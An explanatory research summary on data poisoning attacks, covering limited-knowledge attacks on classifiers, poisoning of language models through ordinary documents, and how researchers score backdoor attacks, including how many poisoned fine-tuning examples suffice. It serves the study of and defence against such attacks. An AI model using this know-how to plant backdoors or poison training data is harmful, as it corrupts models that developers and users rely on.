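Most of the strongest attacks on classifiers assume that the attacker knows the victim's data and model. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) measured how well attacks work without that knowledge. They varied which features, algorithm and training examples the attacker knows about, and which features the attacker can change. Their attack adds correctly labelled examples that resemble a chosen target.

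Hiding features from attackers was the most effective protection for an Android malware detector with 545,333 features. An attacker who knew everything got a malicious app accepted as harmless 50% of the time. An attacker who knew 60% of the features succeeded 12% of the time, and one who knew 20% succeeded 3% of the time. The attackers would not have noticed the low success rate, because the attack seemed to work more than three-quarters of the time in tests on their own stand-in models.

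Hiding an image classifier's design from the attacker gave little protection. The attack succeeded 70% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge and 65% to 67% when they used a smaller network as a stand-in. Restricting which pixels the attacker could change didn't help either. But similar restrictions were effective for systems that combine several sources of data. In a system that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach, the attack succeeded 63% of the time when the attacker could influence many features and 5% when they could influence only a few.

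Limited knowledge seems to hinder attackers less when the target is a language model. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the attackers knew nothing about the model's design, the rest of its data or its later training, and they wrote ordinary documents instead of calculating poison for a particular model. But they can't control whether a developer collects those documents.

### How researchers score attacks on language models

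*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 papers and lists the measures researchers use. The main one is the attack success rate, averaged over inputs with the trigger. Researchers also measure performance on clean inputs, persistence through later training, how well the poison avoids detection, and whether a human would accept its labels. The list does not include distance to a target model. Although language models are parametric, researchers judge attacks on them by the models' outputs, as Vartanian and colleagues did for k-NN.

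The last measure in the review is efficiency, which relates an attack's success to the poison's share of the training data. This is a poor way to compare backdoors, because a share of 1% could mean ten examples in one fine-tuning dataset and 1,000 in another. In the experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten would have failed and 1,000 would have been far more than enough. Papers on backdoors should at least also report the number of poisoned examples, the learning rate and the batch size, because an attack that needs 90 examples under one training procedure may need only 20 under another.
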